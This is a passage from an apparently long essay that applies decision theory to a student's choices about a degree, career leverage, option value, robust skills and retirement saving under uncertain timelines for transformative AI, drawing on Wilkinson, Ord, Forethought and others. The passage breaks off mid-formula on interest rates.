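Philosophers call the reckless position fanaticism, and Wilkinson (2022) accepts the label in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. His main example is a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does research that has a minuscule chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the distant future, as minds running on an exotic form of matter. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he argues that this intuition is unreliable and that rejecting the research has worse implications than accepting it.

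People are bad at judging small probabilities. Wilkinson cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These errors show that people ignore some probabilities they shouldn't, such as 1%. They are weaker evidence that people are wrong to ignore a probability of one in 10²¹, because someone who misjudges a surgical risk can still be right to refuse to hand over his wallet for such a tiny chance of a huge payoff.

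His stronger argument is that a person who avoids fanaticism has to let events she can't affect influence her choices. Suppose the total value of the world has an upper limit. Then the good she can do today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, which depends in part on how many good lives people led in ancient Egypt. She would have to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. In the table above, X dropped out because the student couldn't change it, but anyone who adopts an upper limit has to take such things into account. Wilkinson defends the argument against other philosophers' later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

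### Monton's case for ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, this means Pascal should keep his wallet. Monton warns that people who act on such small probabilities will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

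His argument starts from the usual defence of expected value, that it works out best in the long run. Someone who faces the same gamble thousands of times will get close to the average result. But a person who accepts a one in a quadrillion gamble will not live to repeat it often enough to have any real prospect of winning.

Wilkinson grants that this has some force when a person is deciding about her own life. He thinks it has less force in moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on countless people's choices, and some of the long shots among them will succeed. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao applies related reasoning to a single person, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would rather follow expected value every time when they consider the whole series of decisions they will face.

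Setting a threshold is also difficult. A 50% chance of ten happy years seems well above any sensible limit, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. A person who ignores each of these would give the ten years no value. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, when those ends are improbable enough. They think even this leads to an implausible kind of timidity.

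Another defence of a threshold, which Wilkinson attributes to Nicholas Smith, is that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a reasonable rule must let people treat probabilities near zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same leniency would then apply to the threshold. If a person may ignore anything below one in a billion, she may also ignore two in a billion, then three, and eventually any probability at all.

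Fanaticism also has problems. *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a game in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads, creating 2 happy lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is infinite, so a fanatic prefers playing the game to any prize it can actually produce. If she is given a slightly better version that always creates one extra life, she will then pay $100 to exchange whatever she wins for a fresh play of the ordinary game. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although she could decline it for free and keep her winnings. Philosophers disagree about whether a puzzle with infinite averages is relevant to finite choices, and Kosonen considers the whole debate unresolved.

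According to an online *Summary* of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, arguing that reason may require people neither to take such long shots nor to refuse them. If he is right, the student can't settle her choice by asking what a rational person would do with a one in 230 billion chance.

### The forecasts are not tiny

People sometimes dismiss concern about AI as Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post that defends ignoring some probabilities, criticizes how the phrase has come to mean any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes. Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about probabilities like one in a quadrillion. Even the slowest forecast discussed earlier, from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, implies roughly a 19% chance of AGI within ten years, and the faster forecasts imply chances several times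 higher.

Those figures are for the arrival of AI, and a catastrophe is less likely than that. If one arrival in ten went catastrophically wrong, the panel's 19% would become a risk of about 2%. That is roughly the risk that Wilkinson's patients were wrong to ignore, and it is large enough to take seriously without a theory of tiny probabilities.

The student's own chance of changing the outcome is much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people working on the problem together lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. An average member of the group then lowers it by one in a million. In expectation she saves 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive, but the outcome would almost certainly have been the same without her.

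One in a million is small enough to make people uneasy, but there is a good reason not to round it down to zero. If all 10,000 people ignored their own share, they would together give up the whole percentage point, which is plainly worth having. This argument differs somewhat from Wilkinson's point about countless choices. Transformative AI arrives only once, so the group can't average its luck over many attempts, and the argument relies instead on the shares adding up to a probability that isn't tiny.

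The argument weakens as the estimate shrinks. At one in a million, she can at least point to other people, their projects and the problems they work on. At one in 230 billion, she has no evidence that her work would even help. She might join a company hoping to make its models safer, but mainly help it build them faster.

### Probability times leverage

By the one-in-a-million estimate, working on the problem is worth far more to the world than the money she would lose by leaving. But this doesn't show that she should leave, because she could also finish her degree and work on the problem afterwards. The same 8 billion lives would be at stake, so X multiplies the value of both options and again cancels out. She has to compare how much she could do at different times.

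Her leverage in a scenario is how much difference her effort makes if that scenario comes true. To decide where to aim her effort, she multiplies each scenario's probability by her leverage in it. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes early and an 80% chance that it comes late, preparing for the early scenario is as good as preparing for the late one only if she has four times as much leverage in it. At even odds, any advantage in leverage makes the early scenario the better one to prepare for.

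### Why early scenarios might come first

If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them matters more. The danger is probably also greater, because governments will have had little time to prepare and AI may improve too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. Toby Ord writes in an essay for Forethought that the small number of people now working on AI safety and governance multiplies the value of starting immediately. He believes this sometimes matters more than the chance that slower work would be finished too late.

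He therefore recommends hedging, by which he means giving early scenarios somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. He addresses this advice to governments, academics and civil society. He thinks professionals who already work on AI risk hedge heavily and may have gone further and begun to bet on an early arrival, though he isn't sure, because nobody can see everything they are working on.

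A student can't divide her effort the way a government can, but she can work on whatever others are neglecting. If Ord is right about the professionals, a newcomer may do more good by preparing for transformative change to arrive late than she would guess from the urgency of the people around her.

### Forethought's doubts about early leverage

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) challenges the assumption that effort always counts for more when time is short. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people longer to build money, staff and understanding. The community of people trying to do as much good as they can has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to the note. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

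The note also points out that preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Two of its contributors separately estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding a dictatorship by a handful of people, avoiding other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, putting people with good enough values in power, and avoiding later failures of judgement and cooperation.

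| | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| The other's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 |
| Extra risk reduction needed for 2027 to match 2035 | 29–54% | – |

Both rated 2035 highest. They thought an arrival in 2027 would make it more likely that a few people seize power, and that by 2045 China and other authoritarian countries would probably have more control. So reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would be worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

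The note leaves out how likely each scenario is, so the student has to add it. If she gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2035 an 80% chance, she should favour the early scenario only if her effort would reduce the risk five to six times as much there as in the late one. If she raises the chance of 2027 to 60% after seeing the November 2026 forecasts, that figure drops to between 0.9 and 1.0, and she should favour the early scenario even if her effort would reduce the risk equally in both. The note's adjustment of 29–54% is small compared with the effect of moving the probability from 20% to 60%.

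Forethought calls the note rough, and its two contributors say they might have rated 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their absolute figures also differ by a factor of four or five. The estimates are best taken as a reason to doubt that early scenarios automatically deserve priority, but they don't establish that 2035 does.

Its advice also differs by reader. It suggests that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start work at once should concentrate on the early scenarios. It recommends that donors focus on scenarios nearer 2035, because it would be hard to spend billions usefully on new projects before 2027. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if AI comes later still. A first-year student isn't in any of these groups. She can work but doesn't yet know the field,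 so her leverage in the 2027 scenario depends on how quickly she could become useful.

### Work that pays off slowly

Starting a research field, building an organisation, completing a doctorate and changing career all take years to show results. Ord expects most such projects to achieve less than quicker ones over the next three years, but some grow so much later that they are worth the risk. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that the organisation has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he now considers the book one of the best things he has done.

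These examples come from someone whose projects succeeded. Most new organisations don't grow like that, and people seldom cite their unsuccessful books as evidence about timelines. Ord's general estimate is more cautious. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be her best option about half the time once she allows for AI.

The arithmetic makes that guess plausible. With a median of 12 years, like Ord's, a slow project that needs ten years has a 56% chance of getting them before the change. It is then better than a quick alternative if it would do at least 1.8 times as much good when it succeeds, and people's best option is often several times better than their second best. On the student's mixed forecast, the chance is only 40%, so the slow project has to do at least 2.5 times as much good. If the quick alternative is also more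 valuable because few people are doing it now, the slow one has to be better still.

### Leaving a degree for urgent work

The student's degree is slow-paying work too. To compare it with leaving, she can call the good she would do with a degree, if AI comes after she graduates, 100. Suppose that without the degree she would do 80, because some employers would turn her away, although she would have started four years earlier. Leaving then costs 20 in the late scenario. If AI comes before she graduates, she does nothing useful by staying, and by leaving she does an amount of good E. She should leave if

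p × E > (1 − p) × 20

where p is the chance that AI arrives within four years. She doesn't add a delay for AI to reach her occupation this time, because the chance to influence the technology may be over well before companies start using it to replace programmers.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival within four years | Leaving is better if E is above |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 8% | 225 |
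| Median of 12 years, like Ord's | 21% | 77 |
| The student's mixed forecast | 51% | 19 |

On the panel's forecast, she would have to do more than twice as much good in her first few years as in a whole later career with a degree. On her mixed forecast, about a fifth as much would be enough. The loss in the late scenario matters just as much as the forecast. If working without a degree would halve the good she could do, perhaps because she wants to advance in a government department that requires one, the thresholds for the last two rows increase to 192 and 48.

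E also varies widely between people. A student who already has some relevant skill and an offer from an AI safety organisation could reasonably think E is large. Without an offer, she might spend the first year learning the basics and looking for work, and if AI arrives in 2027 she would have contributed almost nothing. Being afraid of an early arrival doesn't raise E. Neither does the size of the catastrophe, because it multiplies E and the 20 equally.

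The calculation also overstates the benefit of leaving if she could do some useful work while enrolled. If she could do a third as much good in summers and spare hours as she would by leaving, leaving adds only two-thirds of E. With a median of 12 years, the threshold rises from 77 to about 115.

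## Committing in stages and deciding when to change course

The student pays for her degree a term at a time and can stop, although most of the calculations so far have treated it as a single purchase. Her freedom to stop has option value, which is the value of being able to decide later, with more information.

### What the right to stop is worth

The invented degree costs $150,000 and brings in about $616,000 if no change comes. Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that the change will come before she graduates and make the degree worthless, and a 20% chance that it won't come during her career. If she had to pay the whole cost on the first day, she would lose about $27,000 on average (0.2 × $616,000 − $150,000), so she shouldn't enrol.

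Now suppose she pays $50,000 for the first stage, learns for certain whether the change is coming, and then decides whether to pay the other $100,000. She pays it only in the 20% of cases where the degree keeps its value, so her expected gain is 0.2 × ($616,000 − $100,000) − $50,000, or about $53,000. With the same forecast, that is $80,000 more than if she had paid all at once, because in 80% of cases she avoids wasting $100,000. The probability of the change at which she breaks even rises from 76% to about 90%.

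News is rarely that reliable. If the signal is right 75% of the time, she gets an all-clear in 35% of cases, and in more than half of those the change is still coming. If she continues only after an all-clear, her expected gain drops to about $7,000, and it disappears once the accuracy falls to 71%. A signal that is right less than about 56% of the time is no use to her, because its warnings wouldn't make her stop. Once she has paid the first $50,000, even a 17% chance of $616,000 is worth more than the $100,000 still to pay.

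An option is valuable only if the planner could learn something that would lead them to use it. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to choosing a position, although one reader of Toby Ord's essay for Forethought suggested always moving to the position with the most options ahead.

Economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out the general theory for companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of $600, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises raises that to $773, so the company should wait. The argument applies when an investor can't get the money back, doesn't know the future and is free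 to delay. All three are true of someone considering a degree, which nobody can resell.

Kevin Stange's *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment* (2012) estimates that, for the average high school graduate, the option to reconsider makes up 14% of the total value of the opportunity to attend college. The option is worth most to students of moderate aptitude, who probably have the most doubt about whether they will finish. Students learn about their ability from their college grades, which they can get only by enrolling. News about AI, by contrast, reaches people at the same time whether or not they are in college, so our student might give up less to get it by waiting.

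### What waiting costs

If she starts a year later, retires on the same date and no change comes, she loses a year of extra pay, worth about $25,900 today. She saves about $4,400 by paying the costs a year later, so the delay costs her about $21,500. A five-year delay costs about $101,000.

Waiting a year would still lose her less than spending $50,000 on a useless first stage. If conclusive news will arrive in a year whether or not she enrols, and the chance of the change is 80%, waiting is worth about $89,000 and starting about $53,000. Starting is better only if that chance is below about 30%.

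But she may learn nothing useful by waiting a year, since forecasts have moved later and then back again within a single year. She would then face the same choice with one fewer year of work ahead of her. Waiting makes sense if she can say what she expects to learn and by when, such as whether the firm that offered her an internship will hire any graduates this autumn. It makes much less sense if she is waiting for experts to agree.

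### Leave, part-time study, short courses and quitting

A student who has already started a degree can slow down or leave. Suppose she has finished two years of a four-year degree and will know for certain in two years whether the change has made it worthless. The table shows the loss from each plan under each outcome, compared with the best plan for that outcome.

| Plan for the next two years | Loss if no change comes | Loss if the change comes | How she undoes it |
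|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on full-time | $0 | $75,000 | She can't recover the time or money |
| Study half-time, then finish full-time | $26,000 | $37,500 | She takes a full load next term |
| Take leave, then return | $50,000 | $0 | She returns before the leave expires |
| Quit for good | $579,000 | $0 | She reapplies, perhaps without her old credits |

As long as she returns, taking leave costs her far less than quitting if no change comes, and no more than quitting if it does. A 10% chance that she won't return raises the expected loss from taking leave, if no change comes, from $50,000 to about $103,000. Before she goes, she should find out how long the university will hold her place, whether she will keep her scholarship and what happens to her loans. Repayment of American federal student loans generally begins six months after a student leaves or drops below half-time study.

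Part-time study keeps her enrolled, and she can speed up again without applying for readmission. Foreign students on American student visas generally don't have this option because they have to study full-time. Part-time students in the United States also finish much less often than full-time ones, although many have jobs and families that would slow anyone down.

A shorter credential would give her something of value if she left early. The table assumes that half a degree is worth nothing. If the first two years instead earned her a qualification worth $10,000 a year in extra pay, that would be worth about $237,000, and quitting wrongly would cost her about $342,000 instead of $579,000. So when she compares courses, she should ask what qualification she would have if she stopped after each year. She would also lose little by abandoning a one-year certificate, but it may not lead to anything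 further, so she should check whether a degree course would accept its credits.

### Writing down the review dates

In Ord's volcano example, the town needs an evacuation plan before anyone sees signs of an eruption. Similarly, if a student waits until she is frightened to decide what would make her leave, she will probably decide badly. She should write down in advance the date of each review, what she will look at, the result that would change her plan, and what she would then do.

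The result that justifies leaving depends on how close she is to graduating. The table assumes that she pays $37,500 a year and that the change either comes before she graduates or never comes.

| Years completed | Still to pay | Leave only if the chance of the change is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150,000 | 76% |
| 1 | $112,500 | 82% |
| 2 | $75,000 | 89% |
| 3 | $37,500 | 94% |

To connect these thresholds with something she can observe, she has to estimate how likely the observation would be with and without the change. Suppose 70% of graduates from her course usually find a relevant job within six months, and this year only 45% do. She might think a fall that large is 60% likely if the change is coming and 15% likely if it isn't, since a recession could also cause it. If she started with even odds that the change is coming, this fourfold difference raises them to four to one, a probability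 of 80%. At that probability she wouldn't enroll, but if she had already completed a year, she would stay.

She can't multiply the odds by four for every bad figure. Fewer job advertisements and fewer hired graduates are largely the same fact, and counting it twice would raise her probability from 80% to 94%, which would justify leaving even when she has almost finished her course. Changing subjects needs much less evidence than leaving. In the earlier example, the break-even probability for changing subjects was about 20%, for a change that ruins only programming.

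Useful triggers come from the student's occupation. The numbers here are invented, so each reader would need to replace them with the usual figures for her field.

| Person | What she checks | When | Trigger | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science student | Share of last year's class in relevant jobs after six months | Each January | Below 45%, down from 70% | Moves to a joint degree |
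| Medical student drawn to radiology | Job offers to residents finishing at her hospital | Before she ranks specialties | A third have no offer | Ranks a broader specialty first |
| Translator retraining as a court interpreter | Paid bookings for last year's trainees | Before paying for each module | Fewer than half work weekly | Stops after the current module |

She can learn little about any of these from a headline about a new model or forecast. METR's report in November 2026 moved Jurković's median by about two years, but it measured progress inside one AI company and didn't cover jobs for new graduates.

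Triggers based on jobs come late. Ben Aybar graduated in computer science from the University of Chicago and applied for about 50 jobs without getting an interview, the Los Angeles Times reports. By then he had paid for the whole degree. A student who counts replies to internship applications in her second year gets similar information with half the cost still to pay. Her count may reflect her CV more than AI's effect on hiring, so she should pool it with her classmates' counts.

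*Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) recommends something similar for schools, with curriculum rules reviewed when the wage premium for a particular skill shifts. Wages alone are too narrow a measure for a student, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms hired fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI but hardly changed their starting pay.

### Skills that keep their value in several futures

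Peterson warns about what schools choose to teach. In his model, a school divides its students' time between two skills. AI makes one of them, such as routine coding, easier to teach, but also does that work cheaply once the students reach the job market. AI helps less with teaching the other, such as negotiation, and is less able to replace it. A school that values both skills at today's wages schedules more coding lessons because each hour now produces more coding skill. A school that foresaw future wages would schedule fewer, and the difference between the two schools' schedules grows as AI improves.

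This result depends partly on Peterson's assumption that falling wages outweigh easier teaching. His evidence that the skills AI makes easier to teach are also easy to replace is thin. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help in teaching various skills, and a language model ranked the skills by how replaceable they are. For pairs drawn from 90 skills, the two rankings agree on which skill is higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Peterson calls this suggestive and uses it only to motivate the model. A student can still take a rough rule from the model. If an AI tutor makes a skill unusually quick to learn, and a computer can check the answers, she should look harder at who will pay for it.

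In an extension of the model, pay depends on how far a person takes a skill. Peterson assumes that experts earn the most and that people of middling ability earn no more than those who know the basics, because AI does the work in between. Under these assumptions, a student is better off learning either a little coding or enough to become an expert than stopping in the middle. Expertise is the better choice only if the extra pay is worth more than what she would otherwise have learned in that time.

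This is awkward for anyone committing in stages, because every expert must first pass through an intermediate level, and a student who stops there ends up in the worst-paid position. She should therefore review her plan most seriously early on, while she still has only the basics.

Expertise may not be safe either. Peterson cites a study of customer-support staff in which AI helped the least experienced most. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites the same line of research and adds that quality fell slightly among the most skilled. If beginners using AI perform nearly as well as experts, employers have less reason to pay extra for experts.

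Since she can't know which of these patterns will hold, she can compare plans across several futures. The table shows invented yearly premiums.

| | Little changes | AI does routine office work | AI does nearly all computer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming alone | $30,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Programming plus knowledge of how hospitals run | $26,000 | $18,000 | $5,000 |
| Electrician | $15,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

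If she gives the three futures chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the plans are worth an average of $16,500, $19,400 and $17,500 a year. The combined plan has the highest average, although it isn't the best in any single future. If she is 80% sure that little will change and splits the rest equally between the other two futures, programming alone is best, at $24,500 against $23,100. Robust skills cost her $4,000 a year if little changes, so whether they are worth it depends on her forecast.

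### Testing "AI-proof" advice

To fill in such a table, she needs some idea of which skills will last. Christina Paxson, the president of Brown University, told a panel that "none of us know" what students will need in 10, 20 or 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times. Paxson's guess was communication and critical thought, which she considers probably more important than learning Java right now.

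Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, gives four criteria for checking guesses like this. A skill should gain value if it is hard for AI, if people need more of it as they use more AI, if customers buy much more of what it produces when the price falls, and if few others can learn it quickly. Popular advice usually considers only the first.

One example is the advice to learn people skills. Todd recalls that in 2015 the researchers Frey and Osborne expected social skills to resist automation, and that therapy chatbots are now among the most popular uses of AI. This shows that a skill can sound safe for a decade and then not be, though it doesn't show that human therapists have lost work. Many people also have decent social skills already, so a graduate won't stand out by having them. More specific advice would be better, such as learning to represent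 people in court, where clients may insist on a human and the law may require one.

Some advisers told Ava Lawless, a data science student at the University of Virginia, that her field was safe because data scientists build the AI models. Their argument is that her skill complements AI, but a complement can lose its value later. Todd writes that cash machines cut the number of tellers in a bank branch from 21 to 13, but this made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them and total teller employment rose for two decades. Teller employment then fell when online banking automated much more of the job. Lifland and colleagues now think AI will probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, which would be bad for people whose job security depends on building AI.

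Lawless is thinking of switching from data science to studio art because, if she is going to be unemployed, she might as well do something she loves. That makes sense if nobody will hire data scientists, but it leaves out the possibility that somebody will. Art is already her minor, so she can keep both for now.

Manual trades do better on Todd's tests. The internet has little data on physical movement for robots to learn from, and factories make robots by the million, while automating all manual work would take around a billion. But a trade that anyone can enter after a few weeks of training won't pay unusually well, since other displaced workers can enter it too. An electrician's long apprenticeship helps protect her wages.

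Another common suggestion is to become the person who checks the machine's work. Singh and colleagues report that AI writes about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. In their model, human skill is useful as a fallback when the AI fails, so its value depends on how often the AI fails as well as on how good it is when it works. A more reliable system can leave a skilled checker with little to do. Skills also fade when people don't use them. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who had got used to AI help with colonoscopies. Without it, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. A graduate considering a first job as a checker therefore has reason to ask how much of the work she will do herself.

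Any such list goes out of date. Todd also recommended long, messy projects, and noted in June 2025 that AI could do only about an hour of software work at a stretch. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the figure for one model at 16 hours or more, at a 50% success rate. Todd's reasoning may still hold, since METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, but a student who chose her course because of the one-hour figure would have needed to review that choice within a year.

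### Choosing the plan with the smallest worst regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a plan without using probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. Under the rule, the student picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the table of study plans above, the largest regret is $75,000 for carrying on full-time, $50,000 for taking leave, $37,500 for studying half-time and $579,000 for quitting, so she would study half-time.

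Ord counts minimising regret among the common mistakes people make about AI timelines. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but in his view that feeling wouldn't show that they had decided wrongly. He thinks they should choose the plan that does the most good in expectation. The example supports him when the change is unlikely. At a 10% chance, half-time study has an expected loss of about $27,000 and full-time study only $7,500, so choosing half-time study to avoid feeling foolish would cost the student nearly $20,000 in expectation.

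The rule also has a stranger defect. Adding an option she would reject can change which of the others it favours, and it shouldn't. Suppose half-time study isn't available. The largest regret is then $50,000 from leave and $75,000 from full-time study, so the rule favours leave. Now the college offers an intensive programme that would make her $40,000 better off than full-time study if no change comes, and $200,000 worse off than leave if it does. She would never choose it by this rule, but it raises the largest regret from leave to $90,000, while the figure for full-time study stays at $75,000. The rule therefore now favours full-time study.

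Ord's objection is most convincing for work meant to benefit the world. He wants people who work on AI risk to cover different arrival dates between them, so that each can specialise and some will have prepared for whatever happens. A student who plans for the wrong date can't rely on the earnings of people who planned for the right one. That gives her good reason to be cautious, but she can still use probabilities by counting a debt she couldn't repay as more than twice as bad as one half the size.

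Minimising regret is easiest to defend when the probabilities don't clearly favour one option. Ignoring any delay before AI reaches her occupation, the chance of the change within two years would be 4% going by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel alone and about 75% going by the AI Futures Project. If she weights the two equally, the chance is about 40%, and carrying on full-time, studying half-time and taking leave all have an expected loss of about $30,000. A small change in the weights would reverse the ranking. Studying half-time adds almost nothing to her expected loss, and she can't lose more than $37,500 whichever forecast is right.

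## How much to save when savings may not matter

Our student has to buy a degree in large pieces, but she can save any share of her pay and change the amount every month. The effect of transformative change on saving is less clear than its effect on training. Her savings are wasted if everyone dies or becomes rich, but they may be all she has if her wages collapse and she still has to buy food.

### Musk's advice and the reply

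Elon Musk told the podcaster Peter Diamandis that people needn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement" because it won't matter in 10 or 20 years. According to GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement*, Musk expects tens of billions of robots to provide goods and services for next to nothing. Nicholas Juhle, an investment manager quoted in the article, replied that this is easy to say with a net worth of nearly $800 billion. Investment managers depend on people saving, but Juhle is right about who bears the risk. Musk will still be rich if he is wrong, while a nurse who followed his advice may have only a state pension.

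In *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, Schrager (2026) considers four possible futures. If AI resembles the railways or electricity, growth will not rise abruptly and people will still have to pay for their old age. If AI speeds up innovation itself and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years, and human carers may cost more. If AI disappoints, share prices will fall and the government will have less to spend on pensions. She thinks Musk would be right only if AI kills everyone, which she considers too unlikely to base a retirement plan on.

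Schrager's list leaves out the future Musk has in mind, in which nearly everything is free and everyone can have it. The list also shows only that people should save something, and the student needs probabilities to work out how much.

### Denkenberger's rule

David Denkenberger has proposed that people who expect transformative AI multiply their normal saving by the probability that it will not arrive before they retire. On the student's mixed forecast, with a two-year delay before AI reaches her occupation, the chance of no change by year 40 is 22%. If she would normally save 15% of her pay, she would save 3.3% under this rule.

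That figure is right only if every kind of change makes savings useless. The student had guessed that, if change came, there was a two-thirds chance that ordinary life would continue and only her skill would lose its value, in which case she would still need savings. The chance that everyone is dead or rich by year 40 is then one-third of 78%, or 26%, which leaves a 74% chance that her savings will matter. At 74%, the rule gives 11.1% of her pay, more than three times the earlier amount.

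Denkenberger offers the rule as a rough guide, with exceptions. People may want to save more if their employers match their pension contributions or if they expect to lose their jobs soon. His first calculations suggested that people who want to be equally sure of not running out of money should save somewhat more than they would under the rule.

### Why a small chance of an ordinary old age still counts

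A model with two periods shows how much more. Suppose that a woman earns 100 while she works and nothing after she retires, that savings earn no interest, and that q is the probability that they will matter. If she saves S, she spends 100 − S now and S later. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she is spending twice as much. She then chooses S to maximise

ln(100 − S) + q × ln(S)

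At the best choice, a dollar spent now is worth as much as a dollar saved, so 1/(100 − S) = q/S. The share of income she should save is therefore

q/(1 + q)

If savings are certain to matter, she saves half her income. If the probability that they will matter, q, is 20%, she saves a sixth of her income. That is a third of the normal amount, while Denkenberger's rule gives a fifth of it.

People may dislike poverty more than logarithmic utility assumes. Economists measure this with a risk aversion parameter, γ. An extra dollar is worth 2^γ times as much to someone who spends half as much. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. In general, the share saved is q^(1/γ)/(1 + q^(1/γ)), so with a γ of 3 and a q of 20%, she should save about 74% of the normal amount.

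| Chance that savings will matter | Denkenberger's rule | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% of normal saving | 89% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 74% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 54% |

This is because poverty in the ordinary future is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. If q is 20% and she follows the rule, she spends 90 now and has 10 to retire on. With a risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar in that retirement would be worth 729 times as much to her as an extra dollar today. Since she has only a 20% chance of needing it, saving the dollar is worth about 146 times as much as spending it.

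The model exaggerates how much people normally save, since hardly anyone saves half their income. If the normal rate is 15%, a q of 20% reduces saving to about 23% of that with logarithmic utility and 62% with a risk aversion of 3. Denkenberger's rule is therefore nearly right for someone who saves modestly and isn't very afraid of poverty.

A state pension also weakens the case for saving. If the woman in the model will receive a pension of 20 regardless, she would normally save 40. With logarithmic utility and a q of 20%, she should save nothing, which is Musk's advice. With a risk aversion of 3, she should still save 24. So two people who agree about AI can reasonably save very different amounts if one has a reliable pension or is less troubled by living on very little.

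The choice of model matters less for our student, whose q is 74%. In the two-period model, she should save 85% of the normal amount if she has logarithmic utility and 95% if her risk aversion is 3.

She can also correct either mistake later, though saving too little is more expensive to correct than saving too much. Suppose she plans to save $5,000 a year for 43 years, earning 5% a year after inflation, but skips the first ten years because she expects the change. If it doesn't come, she retires with about $400,000 instead of $715,000, unless she raises her later saving to about $8,900 a year. If she instead saves for those ten years and then becomes convinced that the change is near, she can usually still spend the money, perhaps after paying a tax penalty.

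### When wages fall and savings keep their value

Transformative change could make savings useless or leave their value unchanged, but it could also make them more necessary. If AI does most paid work, income will go mainly to people who own machines, land and companies, and someone who has only her labour to sell will be poor in a rich economy. Kaveh Vahdat, who runs an AI company, told GOBankingRates that whether people need savings depends on the social systems that support them, and that he sees no progress towards building such systems.

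A worker earns $80,000 a year in the first half of her career and expects the same in the second. Ignoring retirement, and assuming logarithmic utility and no interest, she has no reason to save, because she will be equally well off in both halves. But if there is a 20% chance that her income in the second half will be only $16,000 a year, from benefits and odd jobs, and savings keep their value, she should save about $14,000 a year in the first half. If the chance is 50%, she should save about $23,000 a year.

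The amount depends on how far her income would fall. If she could still earn $47,000, the typical pay without a degree, the 20% chance would justify saving only about $4,800. The amount also depends on how likely the other futures are. Suppose the chance of the fall to $16,000 stays at 20%, but there is a 40% chance that savings won't matter and a 40% chance of an ordinary future. She should still save about $6,400 a year, even though her savings are more likely not to matter than to be needed to make up for lost income.

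If savings will grow enormously after AI arrives, that can be a reason to save more or to save less, depending on risk aversion. People who expect AI often treat it as a reason to save more. If the worker with a 20% chance of a wage collapse would see her savings grow fivefold in that future, she should save about $20,000 with logarithmic utility, up from $14,000. With a risk aversion of 3, she should save about $12,000, down from $21,000, because she mainly wants to avoid destitution and a smaller sum is now enough.

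A more extreme possibility is that a family's wealth when the change comes decides its position afterwards. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI systems take over the work and each household controls a share of them that depends on how wealthy it was when they were invented. Households therefore save partly to get ahead of one another. Nobody knows whether control of AI would be divided this way, but if it were, a person who had stopped saving because AI was coming would have made a serious mistake.

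### What interest rates might reveal about timing

If investors expected savings to become worthless, they would be reluctant to lend, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this idea to argue that interest rates can help forecast AI. They consider two extremes: AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and AI that kills everyone. People who expect to be either much richer or dead would rather spend now and save less, so both expectations should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

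A textbook formula shows the size of the effect. The real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg + h

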